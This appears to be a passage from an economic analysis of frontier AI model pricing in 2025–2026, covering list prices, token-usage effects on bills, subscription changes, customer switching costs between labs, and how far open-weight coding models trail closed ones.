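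### The list price of the best model

The table shows list prices per million tokens for some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models. Recent prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, OpenAI's *API Pricing* and Anthropic's product page. Prices for GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 come from the price tracker UsagePricing. The last column combines input and output prices using Epoch AI's mix of three input tokens to one output token.

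| Model | On sale | Input | Output | Mixed price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30.00 | $60 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | $4.38 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | $3.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 | $4.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | By March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 | $5.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | By June 2026 | $5.00 | $30 | $11.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10.00 | $50 | $20.00 |
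| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8.00 | $40 | $16.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $15.00 | $75 | $30.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 | November 2025 to July 2026 | $5.00 | $25 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10.00 | $50 | $20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8.00 | $40 | $16.00 |

GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025, cost 91% less than GPT-4 had in 2023. Over the next 13 months, the price of OpenAI's best model rose almost sixfold, and after November's cut it is still more than four times the price of GPT-5.

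Customers did not have to pay more for what they already had. GPT-5 was still on sale at its original price in March 2026, after two successors had come out. OpenAI's mid-range GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output, slightly more than GPT-5 and about a third of the price of GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra opened a new tier above the Sol models, and its buyers pay extra for quality. The price-ceiling formula would predict that premium even if buyers could switch suppliers for free.

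Prices have fallen more steadily for cheaper models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

Input and output prices also don't reflect a large drop in the cost of running coding agents. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, by eesel, a company that sells AI customer support, Fable 5.1 had the same input and output prices as Fable 5. But Anthropic cut the price of loading a million cached tokens from $1 to $0.25, and then to $0.20 with Fable 5.2. The average coding session in *TraceLab*, which loads 12.3 million cached tokens, would have cost $21.38 on Fable 5 and $12.15 on Fable 5.1, and costs $9.72 on Fable 5.2. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, input and output prices fell by 20%, while the cost of the session fell by 55%.

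### Why bills rise when token prices fall

Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Zitron, cited earlier, put it at one quarter. Uber had encouraged heavy use with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by usage. *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over* (Orosa) reports that Claude Code spread across about 5,000 engineers and that heavy users cost $2,000 a month each.

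If all 5,000 engineers had cost that much, the bill would have been $120 million a year, or about 3.5% of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025. Uber could afford it, but had badly underestimated its engineers' usage. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, also struggled to connect the spending with useful new features for customers, saying "that link is not there yet." A company in that position may limit its engineers' usage long before it considers another supplier.

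Budgets like Uber's are hard to set partly because of reasoning tokens, which customers pay for at the output rate but do not see. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that setting the same model to high effort raised the average cost of a call by about one cent compared with leaving the setting alone, or about $10,000 over a million calls. The cost per correct answer also rose.

Long agent sessions add far more tokens. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as chats with a model about code. The software resends the whole conversation at each step, so the total grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, an agent has sent 275,000 tokens after ten steps and about 25 million after 100. With caching, customers still pay for these tokens, but most are billed at a much lower price.

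Much of the extra spending achieves little. When Bai and colleagues ran the same problem repeatedly, the success rate rose slightly between the cheapest run and the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Agents also tended to use more tokens on problems that none of the models solved, and customers pay for failed attempts too.

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can also change a customer's bill. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7, and the Fable models also use it. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 20% more tokens, the customer pays 20% more for that text at the same list price. Differences between models can be larger. *RealityBench* (2026), which tests how well models describe physical work in pictures, gave several models the same 1,378 items. The average prompt was 527 tokens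 for Google's Gemma 4 models and 1,333 for its Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

The best models tend to use more resources. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that a fixed level of ability becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running the newest frontier models becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive. Customers who always move to the best model can therefore face rising bills, even though cheaper models soon match each one they leave behind.

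### When the cheaper model costs more

Since models use such different numbers of tokens, a low list price doesn't guarantee a low bill. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, tested eight reasoning models on 12 sets of tasks, including mathematics, science questions, programming and work by agents. It compared every pair of models on every set, and in 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, has a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's, but cost 38% more across all the tasks.

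The main reasons were the amount of reasoning and, for agents, the number of steps. In one example from the first version of the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both correctly solved a problem about the chances of winning a lottery by the same method, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Gemini's answer cost about two and a half times as much, although its price per output token was about a fifth of GPT-5.2's. When Chen and colleagues left reasoning tokens out of the bills in that version, the number of reversals fell by 70%.

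The largest reversal was 28-fold, between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of general-knowledge questions. The comparison is a little unfair because Haiku seems not to have used extended reasoning on those questions. The largest gap Chen and colleagues highlight between two models that did use it is about sixfold.

Which model was cheaper also depended on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the list price of GPT-5.2. A set of short factual questions cost $41 with Opus 4.6 and $69 with GPT-5.2, while competition mathematics cost $9.45 with Opus 4.6 and $6.19 with GPT-5.2.

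*The Price of Thinking* notes two important limits of the study. Chen and colleagues used only one reasoning setting for each model, so a buyer could reduce some of these bills by choosing a lower one. They also compared costs separately from quality, and a more expensive model may give better answers.

*RealityBench* found the same mismatch among newer models in October 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $1.20 per million output tokens, less than half the $2.50 price of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. But DeepSeek used an average of 4,903 reasoning tokens per item, while Gemini used none, so the whole test cost $8.67 with DeepSeek and $0.73 with Gemini.

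These results make it harder for a rival to win customers with a low list price, because buyers can't know what they would save until they try their own work on both models. They also help the sellers of expensive models. According to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task. OpenAI estimates that Astra cost less per task than its earlier models despite its higher token price. OpenAI picked the tests behind that estimate, so the estimate is weak evidence about any particular customer's work. But if it is roughly right, much of the sixfold rise in OpenAI's top list price did not show up in customers' bills.

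### Raising a price without changing the list price

A seller can also charge more by changing what a plan includes. In June 2025, Cursor, a code editor that resells the labs' models, replaced the 500 fast requests in its $20 monthly plan with $20 worth of model use at API prices. Some subscribers used this up quickly and received unexpected charges. In early July, Cursor apologised and offered refunds, but it kept the new system.

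GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs Copilot, gave its customers more warning. Heavy use had led it to pause new sign-ups for several plans, according to Neowin's *It's official*. In April 2026 it announced that every plan would move to usage-based billing on 1 June. GitHub used to count requests, but it now charges for input, output and cached tokens at each model's API rate. Monthly fees stayed the same, and each plan includes credits worth its fee, according to The Decoder's *GitHub Copilot switches to token-based billing in June 2026*. Business customers also received extra credits until August.

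Light users of Copilot may not have noticed any difference. The Pro plan's $10 of credits would pay for 16 coding sessions at the median cost in *TraceLab*, $0.61, but only about one at the average cost, $9.70. A subscriber who used to run long agent sessions every day now has to pay several times as much or stop running them.

The labs have also moved some large customers to metered billing. OpenAI now charges for ChatGPT by the token under some enterprise agreements. In early 2026, some large customers responded to such changes by limiting their employees' use.

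Labs have had mixed results with tighter subscription limits. OpenAI halved the usage included in its $200 plan between June and October 2026 and still sells it at that price, but Anthropic withdrew planned cuts to its subscribers' allowances.

Another way to raise prices is to leave the best model out of subscription plans. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 at twice the API price of Opus 4.8, it included the model in its Pro, Max and Team plans only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use it, according to *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*. By November, Anthropic was offering Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans, although it recommended the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. The effort setting can also raise a customer's bill without a new model or a change in token prices, according to eesel's *Claude Opus 5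 pricing in 2026* (2026).

Labs can also withdraw cheap options. OpenAI's Flex service halves the price for customers who accept slower answers, but the company is winding it down and does not offer it on new models. Customers using GPT-6.2 Astra can instead get 30% off if they wait up to two hours, or 40% off if they wait up to eight. Those who can wait longer still get half price through batch processing.

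OpenAI has also closed fine-tuning, the service that lets customers train their own version of a model, to new users. Firms that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini can use their version only until OpenAI retires the original model. They will then have to adapt another model, but they won't necessarily pay more for tokens. Their version costs $0.80 for input and $3.20 for output, while GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's current small model, costs $0.10 and $0.50.

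Finally, both labs charge 10% more when customers need their data processed in a particular place. OpenAI applies this surcharge only to models released since 5 March 2026. A bank or public agency may have no choice about where it processes data, so the surcharge is a small price rise aimed at customers who can't easily avoid it.

### The price cuts of 2026

While some sellers metered their plans, others cut prices. In June 2026, Google cut the price of its entry-level AI plan by 38%, from $7.99 to $4.99 a month. OpenAI and Anthropic followed with cuts, the largest of which was 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, at the cheap end of the range. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the price of the models they replaced, according to Yotta Labs.

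Prices for the best models have moved together. GPT-6 Astra launched in September at $10 and $50, the same as Anthropic was charging for Fable 5.1. By the end of November, both labs had new flagships at $8 and $40. In Bertrand's model, one lab would undercut the other, and something like that seems to have happened with cheaper models, which compete with open-weight ones. With the flagships, each lab may have matched the other's cut to avoid losing customers, or neither may want to start a price war over models that earn a high margin. List prices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

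### Whether any large price rise has stuck

No lab has yet sustained a large price increase for customers who kept using the same product. Zhu's index, which would reflect widespread increases in the API prices of existing models, shows a small decline.

OpenAI has scheduled one such increase. On 1 March 2027, its Ultrafast service, which returns answers more quickly, will go from three times the standard rate for GPT-6.2 Astra to six times, doubling the price of output from $120 to $240 per million tokens. This will be an unusually clean test of how customers respond to a price increase, since the product stays the same and they know the date in advance. But they can avoid the increase by accepting slower answers from the same model, so it will mainly test how much they value speed, rather than whether they can leave OpenAI.

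New models can undo a planned price increase, as happened after an earlier promotion. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional price of $4 for input and $20 for output until 30 November 2026. By then, GPT-6.2 Sol was available for half that price, so few customers had a reason to pay more for the older model.

Cursor's and GitHub's pricing changes have lasted, and they were large for heavy users. But both companies resell other firms' models. A reseller's marginal cost is the API price, so a flat plan can be a subsidy even when the lab profits on every token. Ending that subsidy is different from charging a high markup because customers can't leave. GitHub's customers also now pay API rates that the labs have been cutting.

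The strongest sign of pricing power is that Anthropic kept its Opus models at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026. Over roughly the same period, its revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 70 cents to more than $2. Anthropic may have been keeping the savings from cheaper inference, as a lab with locked-in customers could. But better models, fuller use of its chips or a smaller share of compute used for training could also have raised that ratio. Anthropic cut the output price to $20 when it released Opus 5.5, passing some of the gain on to customers.

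## How hard it is for customers to leave

A lab with locked-in customers could keep the savings from cheaper inference, as Anthropic may have done with its Opus models. How much it could keep depends on how difficult and expensive it would be for those customers to leave.

### A firm of 100 programmers

Suppose all 100 programmers at a software firm use one lab's coding agent, and the firm is considering switching to another lab's. The table gives invented figures for the work this would take, in staff days. The last column is for a firm that already uses both labs and lets the new agent do most of the conversion.

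| What the firm must redo or give up | First move (staff days) | Already uses both labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and instruction files about the firm's code | 15 | 3 |
| Connections to the code store, ticket system and databases | 10 | 2 |
| Security and legal approval | 30 | 0 |
| Tests of the new agent's work | 25 | 4 |
| Staff habits (two days of slower work each, or half a day) | 200 | 50 |
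| What the old agent has stored in memory about projects | 5 | 1 |
| Committed spending ($15,000 of unused credit, counted as 15 days) | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 60 |

At $1,000 per staff day, the first move costs $300,000 and the prepared firm's move costs $60,000. If a firm expects to stay with the new lab for a year, its current lab can charge more than a rival with an equally good model, by up to the cost of the move over that year. The larger the firm's bill, the smaller this premium is as a percentage.

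| Monthly bill per programmer | Yearly bill for the firm | Premium, first move | Premium, already uses both labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $120,000 | 250% | 50% |
| $500 | $600,000 | 50% | 10% |
| $1,500 | $1.8 million | 17% | 3% |
| $9,568 | $11.5 million | 2.6% | 0.5% |

The $1,500 row is close to what the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users on enterprise plans spend, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The last row comes from Ramp, which issues corporate cards to American businesses and publishes data on what they buy. The figure is the median AI bill per employee for September among the 1% of Ramp's customers that spend the most. Those firms account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic in Ramp's data.

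In percentage terms, lock-in is probably weakest among the customers who bring in most of the money. Heavy users have usually built more around the agent, which is why PitchBook's Rolfes expects them to stay. But even if the first switch cost such a firm four times as much, its lab could charge only about 10% extra. The 250% at the top of the table is unrealistic because programmers who hardly use an agent lose little time by changing it, and the firm could stop paying for it.

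Committed spending is the switching cost that a lab can most easily increase. If the firm had also committed to spend at least $300,000 with its current lab over the coming year, with no right to cancel, leaving would cost about twice as much.

### What makes leaving cheaper

Agents can now do part of the work of switching from one product to another. *Quick impressions* (Ghinda, 2026) describes a week in which Ghinda, a Ruby programmer, used Codex more than Claude. Ghinda had tried to keep the two equally well equipped but had written more skills (reusable instructions and scripts) for Claude and had not copied them all to Codex. Ghinda solved this by asking Codex to convert the folder of Claude skills. Habits were harder to change, and when a bug felt urgent, Ghinda still opened Claude, which was familiar but not necessarily better.

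Shared standards make it easier to keep connected tools when switching labs. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a common way for applications to offer their tools and data to AI systems. A firm that has connected its ticket system through the protocol can let another lab's agent use the same connection. Many suppliers also accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so switching a program to another supplier may require little more than a new address and model name. Routing services such as OpenRouter simplify switching further by sending each request to whichever model the developer selects.

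Firms that buy through a cloud company may also avoid some of the paperwork of switching models, since they have already approved the supplier and can often get competing models on the same bill.

Testing is only partly a barrier to switching labs, because a careful firm also has to test each new model from its existing lab, and in 2026 the labs released new ones every few months. Security approval for one of a lab's models doesn't always cover the next. Anthropic requires 30 days' storage of customers' data for its Fable models, so a firm that had approved Opus might have to start another review or stay with the older model.

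### What the labs do to make leaving harder

Anthropic has been moving large customers to non-cancellable multi-year contracts that offer cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend, according to Herrera and Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. So far these contracts cover little of its business. Sacra reports that customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases by the end of September, which is less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone. Much of its other revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

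Labs also offer to run more of the customer's system. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic provides the computers and software that keep an agent working through a long task, and charges $0.08 per hour of activity on top of the price of tokens. The customer sets up the agent's tools, permissions and instructions there. A customer who switched to another lab's model would have to rebuild that setup elsewhere, which is much more work than changing a model name.

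Many firms are wary of depending on one model provider. In August 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 169 organisations with at least 100 employees (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). It asked where they expected to keep the main system that decides which agents run and what each may access. 26% expected to use a service managed by a model provider, and 33% expected to combine one with outside software. When asked for their main concern about letting a model provider control this system, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools and 16% chose lock-in. These concerns overlap, since a firm that can't easily use another lab's model is partly locked in. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mid-sized companies outside the technology industry.

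### The 2026 disputes over third-party tools

The most contested tactic was tying cheap subscriptions to a lab's own coding tool. OpenCode is an independent coding agent that works with models from several labs. Some programmers used it with their Claude subscriptions, getting Anthropic's discount in a tool Anthropic didn't control. OpenCode allowed this by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as the official software, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*.

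On 9 January 2026, at about 02:20 UTC, Anthropic's servers began rejecting these connections without notice. Users of OpenCode, Cline, RooCode and other tools saw a message that their credential was "only authorized for use with Claude Code", as *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* recounts. Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, gave technical instability as the main reason. The company lifted the bans that some accounts had received in the process.

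Some subscribers cancelled. OpenCode soon released a version, developed with OpenAI, that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions, according to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026).

In February, Anthropic changed its terms to explicitly prohibit using Claude subscriptions in third-party agents. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (18 February 2026) puts the subscribers' discount at about tenfold and notes that OpenAI still allowed its own subscribers to use outside agents. On 5 April, Claude subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw, a popular third-party agent, and similar tools. Subscribers could buy extra usage or pay API prices, and Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's fee, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*.

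A programmer whose monthly token use would cost $400 at API prices pays $200 in Claude Code on the $200 plan, but $400 in OpenCode. The lower price is a reason to learn the commands and habits particular to Anthropic's tool. Someone who works in OpenCode can switch to another lab's model without having to learn a new tool.

But Anthropic also had a reason to limit costs, since an agent that runs all day may use nearly all of a flat plan's allowance. The restrictions therefore don't prove that Anthropic was trying to lock customers in.

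OpenAI had more to gain and less to lose from openness, because Codex had less than 25% as many weekly users as Claude Code in the first quarter. By welcoming OpenCode, it let Anthropic's unhappy subscribers change labs without changing tools. Tying a discount to one tool can therefore drive away customers who care more about keeping the tool they already use than about which model it runs.

### Market shares and renewals

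Ramp's figures show how many of its customers pay each lab. They come from card and bill payments rather than a survey, and Ramp publishes them at its own expense. Its customers include many start-ups and technology firms, and the data leave out large companies that use other payment systems.

| 2026 | Businesses on Ramp paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | 41% | 39% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
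| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The May figures come from Сизов (2026), *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, the August figures from Marshall, the September figures from SaaStr, and the October figures from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

Anthropic's lead is recent. Its share nearly quadrupled in the year to spring 2026 (Ramp, 2026), but most of the companies that joined it did not leave OpenAI. Ramp found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. The October figures also imply a large overlap. Only 56.8% of businesses on Ramp paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers, must have paid both labs.

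About 4% of each lab's business customers cancel every month, according to the same Ramp analysis. At that rate, 39% would leave within a year, which is a lot for business software. Ramp concludes that firms were not replacing OpenAI with Anthropic, because OpenAI's cancellation rate would then have been higher than Anthropic's. But equal rates could also result from firms moving in both directions. Cancellation rates also don't count the switching that matters most to a lab's revenue, since a firm can move 90% of its work to a rival and keep a few seats with its old supplier.

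Spending data show some shift between labs. Marshall reports that in the week of 7 September, developers on OpenRouter spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. But Anthropic still received 60.5% of token spending by businesses on Ramp in late October.

Fast growth in spending by the customers who stay can hide the loss of many others in Anthropic's own retention figure. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning the previous year's customers spent nine times as much as before, where PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated 140%. If customers who had supplied half of the previous year's revenue had all left, the others would have had to spend 18 times as much to produce the same figure.

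The 11,900 customers that each pay Anthropic over $100,000 a year are a better place to look for lock-in. They spent $26.1 billion in the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each and 74% of Anthropic's revenue. Tully notes that there were 950 customers of this size a year earlier, so at least 92% of the current ones have passed $100,000 since then. Few of them can have been through several annual renewals at this level of spending, and none has faced a large rise in the price of the model it already uses.

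A large customer can leave for reasons other than price or quality. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude for Legal. Using a second supplier is an inexpensive way for such a company to depend less on a lab that also competes with it.

### Codex, Claude Code and Anthropic's slow quarter

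Coding agents are the clearest case of customers shifting between products. Claude Code's revenue run rate rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to over $14 billion in June, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of the year. OpenAI then improved the model and released a desktop app, and by 3 June Codex had over 5 million weekly users, according to Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026). About a fifth of them weren't programmers.

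In August the head of Codex announced 20 million weekly users. OpenAI had reported 10 million users in July, when its milestones also included ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. TickerTrends, a company that tracks such data, found that Codex grew only 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August, so it must be measuring something different, or most of the growth came later. It also found that Claude Code grew 5.2% over the same period, so many of Codex's new users must have been people who had never used Claude Code or who now used both.

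Some people did switch. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collects complaints from the programmers' forum Hacker News. One commenter with a project due used up a Claude limit in about ten minutes and subscribed to Codex, then downgraded to a cheaper Claude plan and bought OpenAI's $200 plan. An anonymous website that documents AI's faults chose these few complaints, so they show how easily a subscriber can switch but not how many did.

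Within weeks some programmers were returning to Anthropic, according to *Codex Users Are Fleeing to Claude Code* (Schmalbach, 2026). On 29 September, a week after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, OpenAI had halved the usage allowance on its $200 plan and introduced a $500 plan. Schmalbach's evidence is one developer's blog, but the labs seem to have taken the risk of losing customers seriously. Megalaa and colleagues think OpenAI's generous usage limits forced Anthropic to drop planned cuts to its own limits several times.

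Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the same months, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan. It added $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Price cuts and discounts account for about $600 million of the $1.4 billion difference, so Codex can't account for all of it. SaaStr also points to Opus 5.5, which cut customers' cost per task by about 40%, but that model came out about a week before the quarter ended, so it can't have caused a weak August.

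Among the heaviest spenders on Ramp, monthly AI spending per employee fell 13% between July and August. That figure covers all suppliers, so moving the same spending from Anthropic to OpenAI would not have lowered it. These firms must have used less AI, paid less for it or moved work to cheaper models.

Quality probably mattered too. Mowshowitz cites users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, the data-storage rule for Fable and a strong new model from OpenAI. Kharazian said in August that developers were increasingly choosing GPT-5.6 Sol and that Fable 5 had disappointed. If so, Anthropic's customers could leave easily enough to do so after a few months of weaker models. The damage did not last, however. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

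### Programmers, large firms and consumers

Programmers who pay for their own plans are the least locked in. They compare usage limits closely, and they can subscribe to a second agent in minutes and have it convert their files. The main obstacle to switching is the few days it takes to get used to a new agent, and this shrinks once they have used both.

Large enterprises face much higher total costs to switch, and some are probably locked in for a year or two. The most exposed are banks, insurers and public bodies with slow approvals and modest use, and firms that let a lab run their agents. A lab could raise its price by a noticeable percentage before these customers found it worthwhile to leave. But in VentureBeat's survey, 121 of the 169 organisations named an agent platform that they were considering adopting, adding or replacing within a year. Of the 45 that used Anthropic's platform,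 only 17 called it their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 that used OpenAI's. This gap may not be typical, because the leading platform changed between survey rounds as the sample changed.

New suppliers can also win customers quickly. The share of Ramp's business customers that paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. Ramp argues that the AI suppliers with real lock-in are diversified companies such as Google and Microsoft. Their customers already depend on them for office software or cloud services, and may accept a slightly worse or more expensive model to avoid adding another supplier.

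There is much less evidence about consumers. ChatGPT had over 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in the same month, but these counts don't show how many users would leave if the price rose. A consumer who leaves loses saved conversations, the app's memory of personal details, and a habit. Losing these costs little money, but it may be enough to keep someone from switching away from a $20 plan to save $5. Brand may matter more, and Kharazian, in *How did Anthropic do it?*, suggests that the choice between OpenAI and Anthropic could become a sign of identity, like the colour of message bubbles on an iPhone. A lab could then charge loyal customers a little more, but probably not much more while free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini are available.

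## Cheaper open models in coding

A coding agent's work is easier to check than most of what people ask language models to do. A team comparing two models can give both the same 50 bugs from last month and count how many fixes pass the tests, but there is no similar count for comparing two models' business plans.

Programmers also have a good reason to compare prices, because the average session in *TraceLab* used almost 13 million tokens, so a lower token price soon reduces their bill. They have the skills to switch, either by changing a model's name in a settings file or by running a downloaded model on rented machines. Open-weight models therefore threaten the labs most in coding, where products such as Claude Code give the labs a lot to lose.

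### Who earns money from a free model

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Two days later, nine companies were selling access to it, according to ModelIndex's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Only Amazon had paid to train it. The other companies, called hosts, download the weights, run them on chips they own or rent, and charge by the token. Because they all sell the same model, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it, much as in Bertrand's model of price competition.

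Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, is more expensive, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. The table applies several sellers' prices to the average *TraceLab* session, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens.

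| Model and seller | New input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Average session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ergo, InferenceNet | $0.90 | $0.027 | $2.70 | $0.95 |
| Ergo, Amazon | $1.00 | $0.03 | $3.00 | $1.05 |
| Ergo, Io Net | $1.00 | $0.08 | $3.00 | $1.67 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $6.09 |
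| Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic | $10.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $9.72 |

(Anthropic's prices for new input include storing it in the cache.)

Io Net and Amazon charge the same input and output prices for Ergo, but the session costs 59% more on Io Net because of cached tokens. Cached tokens are also why Kimi's bill is only a third lower than Opus's, although its list price is half as high.

A firm can also run an open model itself, but this saves money only if it keeps the machines busy. Suppose a server rents for $30 an hour and can produce 15 million output tokens in that time. A host that keeps it busy 80% of the time pays $2.50 per million tokens and can make a profit at $3. A firm whose programmers use it 20% of the time pays $10 per million, so buying from the host would be cheaper.

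The maker of an open model earns nothing when other hosts sell it unless the licence requires a payment, so it has to make money in other ways. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises the company's own apps, a coding tool and an API. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, so nobody else could offer the model for 12 days. It also charges double for a version that runs two to three times faster.

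A shortage of chips gives Moonshot another reason to publish its weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its previous model, Kimi K3, in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. With the weights published, other companies could run the model for customers Moonshot had to turn away. Moonshot would earn little directly from this, but its model would become better known.

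Amazon earns money from renting out computers, and increasingly from its own chips. It launched Ergo alongside a new chip-and-computing system, and *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes the two as a joint attempt to offer businesses much cheaper AI. Ergo runs on other hardware too, but Amazon optimised it for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). If Ergo brings more work to Amazon's data centres, the added revenue can cover the model's cost even if the model itself never makes a profit.

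### How far behind the open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that two open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, were about three months and six months behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts old and new models on one scale. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score.

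Kimi scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Earlier open models had similar lags at release, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Raschka points out that labs may have had equally good models in private before they released them.

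Other estimates are close to this. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks of less than eight hours. This is too generous, because the measure counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds at half of them, and few firms would accept that failure rate.

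The gap is wider on tests that model makers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Makers can tune their models to public tests, and the answers sometimes end up in the training data.

Results that Amazon (2026) published at Ergo's launch show the same pattern in coding. One of the two tests, DeepSWE, is public. Amazon drew the tasks in the other, AI SWE, from its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training data. Both scores are the percentage of tasks a model solves in one attempt.

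| Model | DeepSWE (public) | AI SWE (held out) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 75.2 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.1 | 40.8 |

Kimi beats Opus 5.5 by almost seven points on the public test and trails it by 27 on the other test. Amazon had an interest in Ergo looking good and may have designed Ergo for work like its own, so Ergo's lead over Kimi on AI SWE is less certain than the newest closed models' lead over both. But Ergo also beats GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which many firms were paying for in June.

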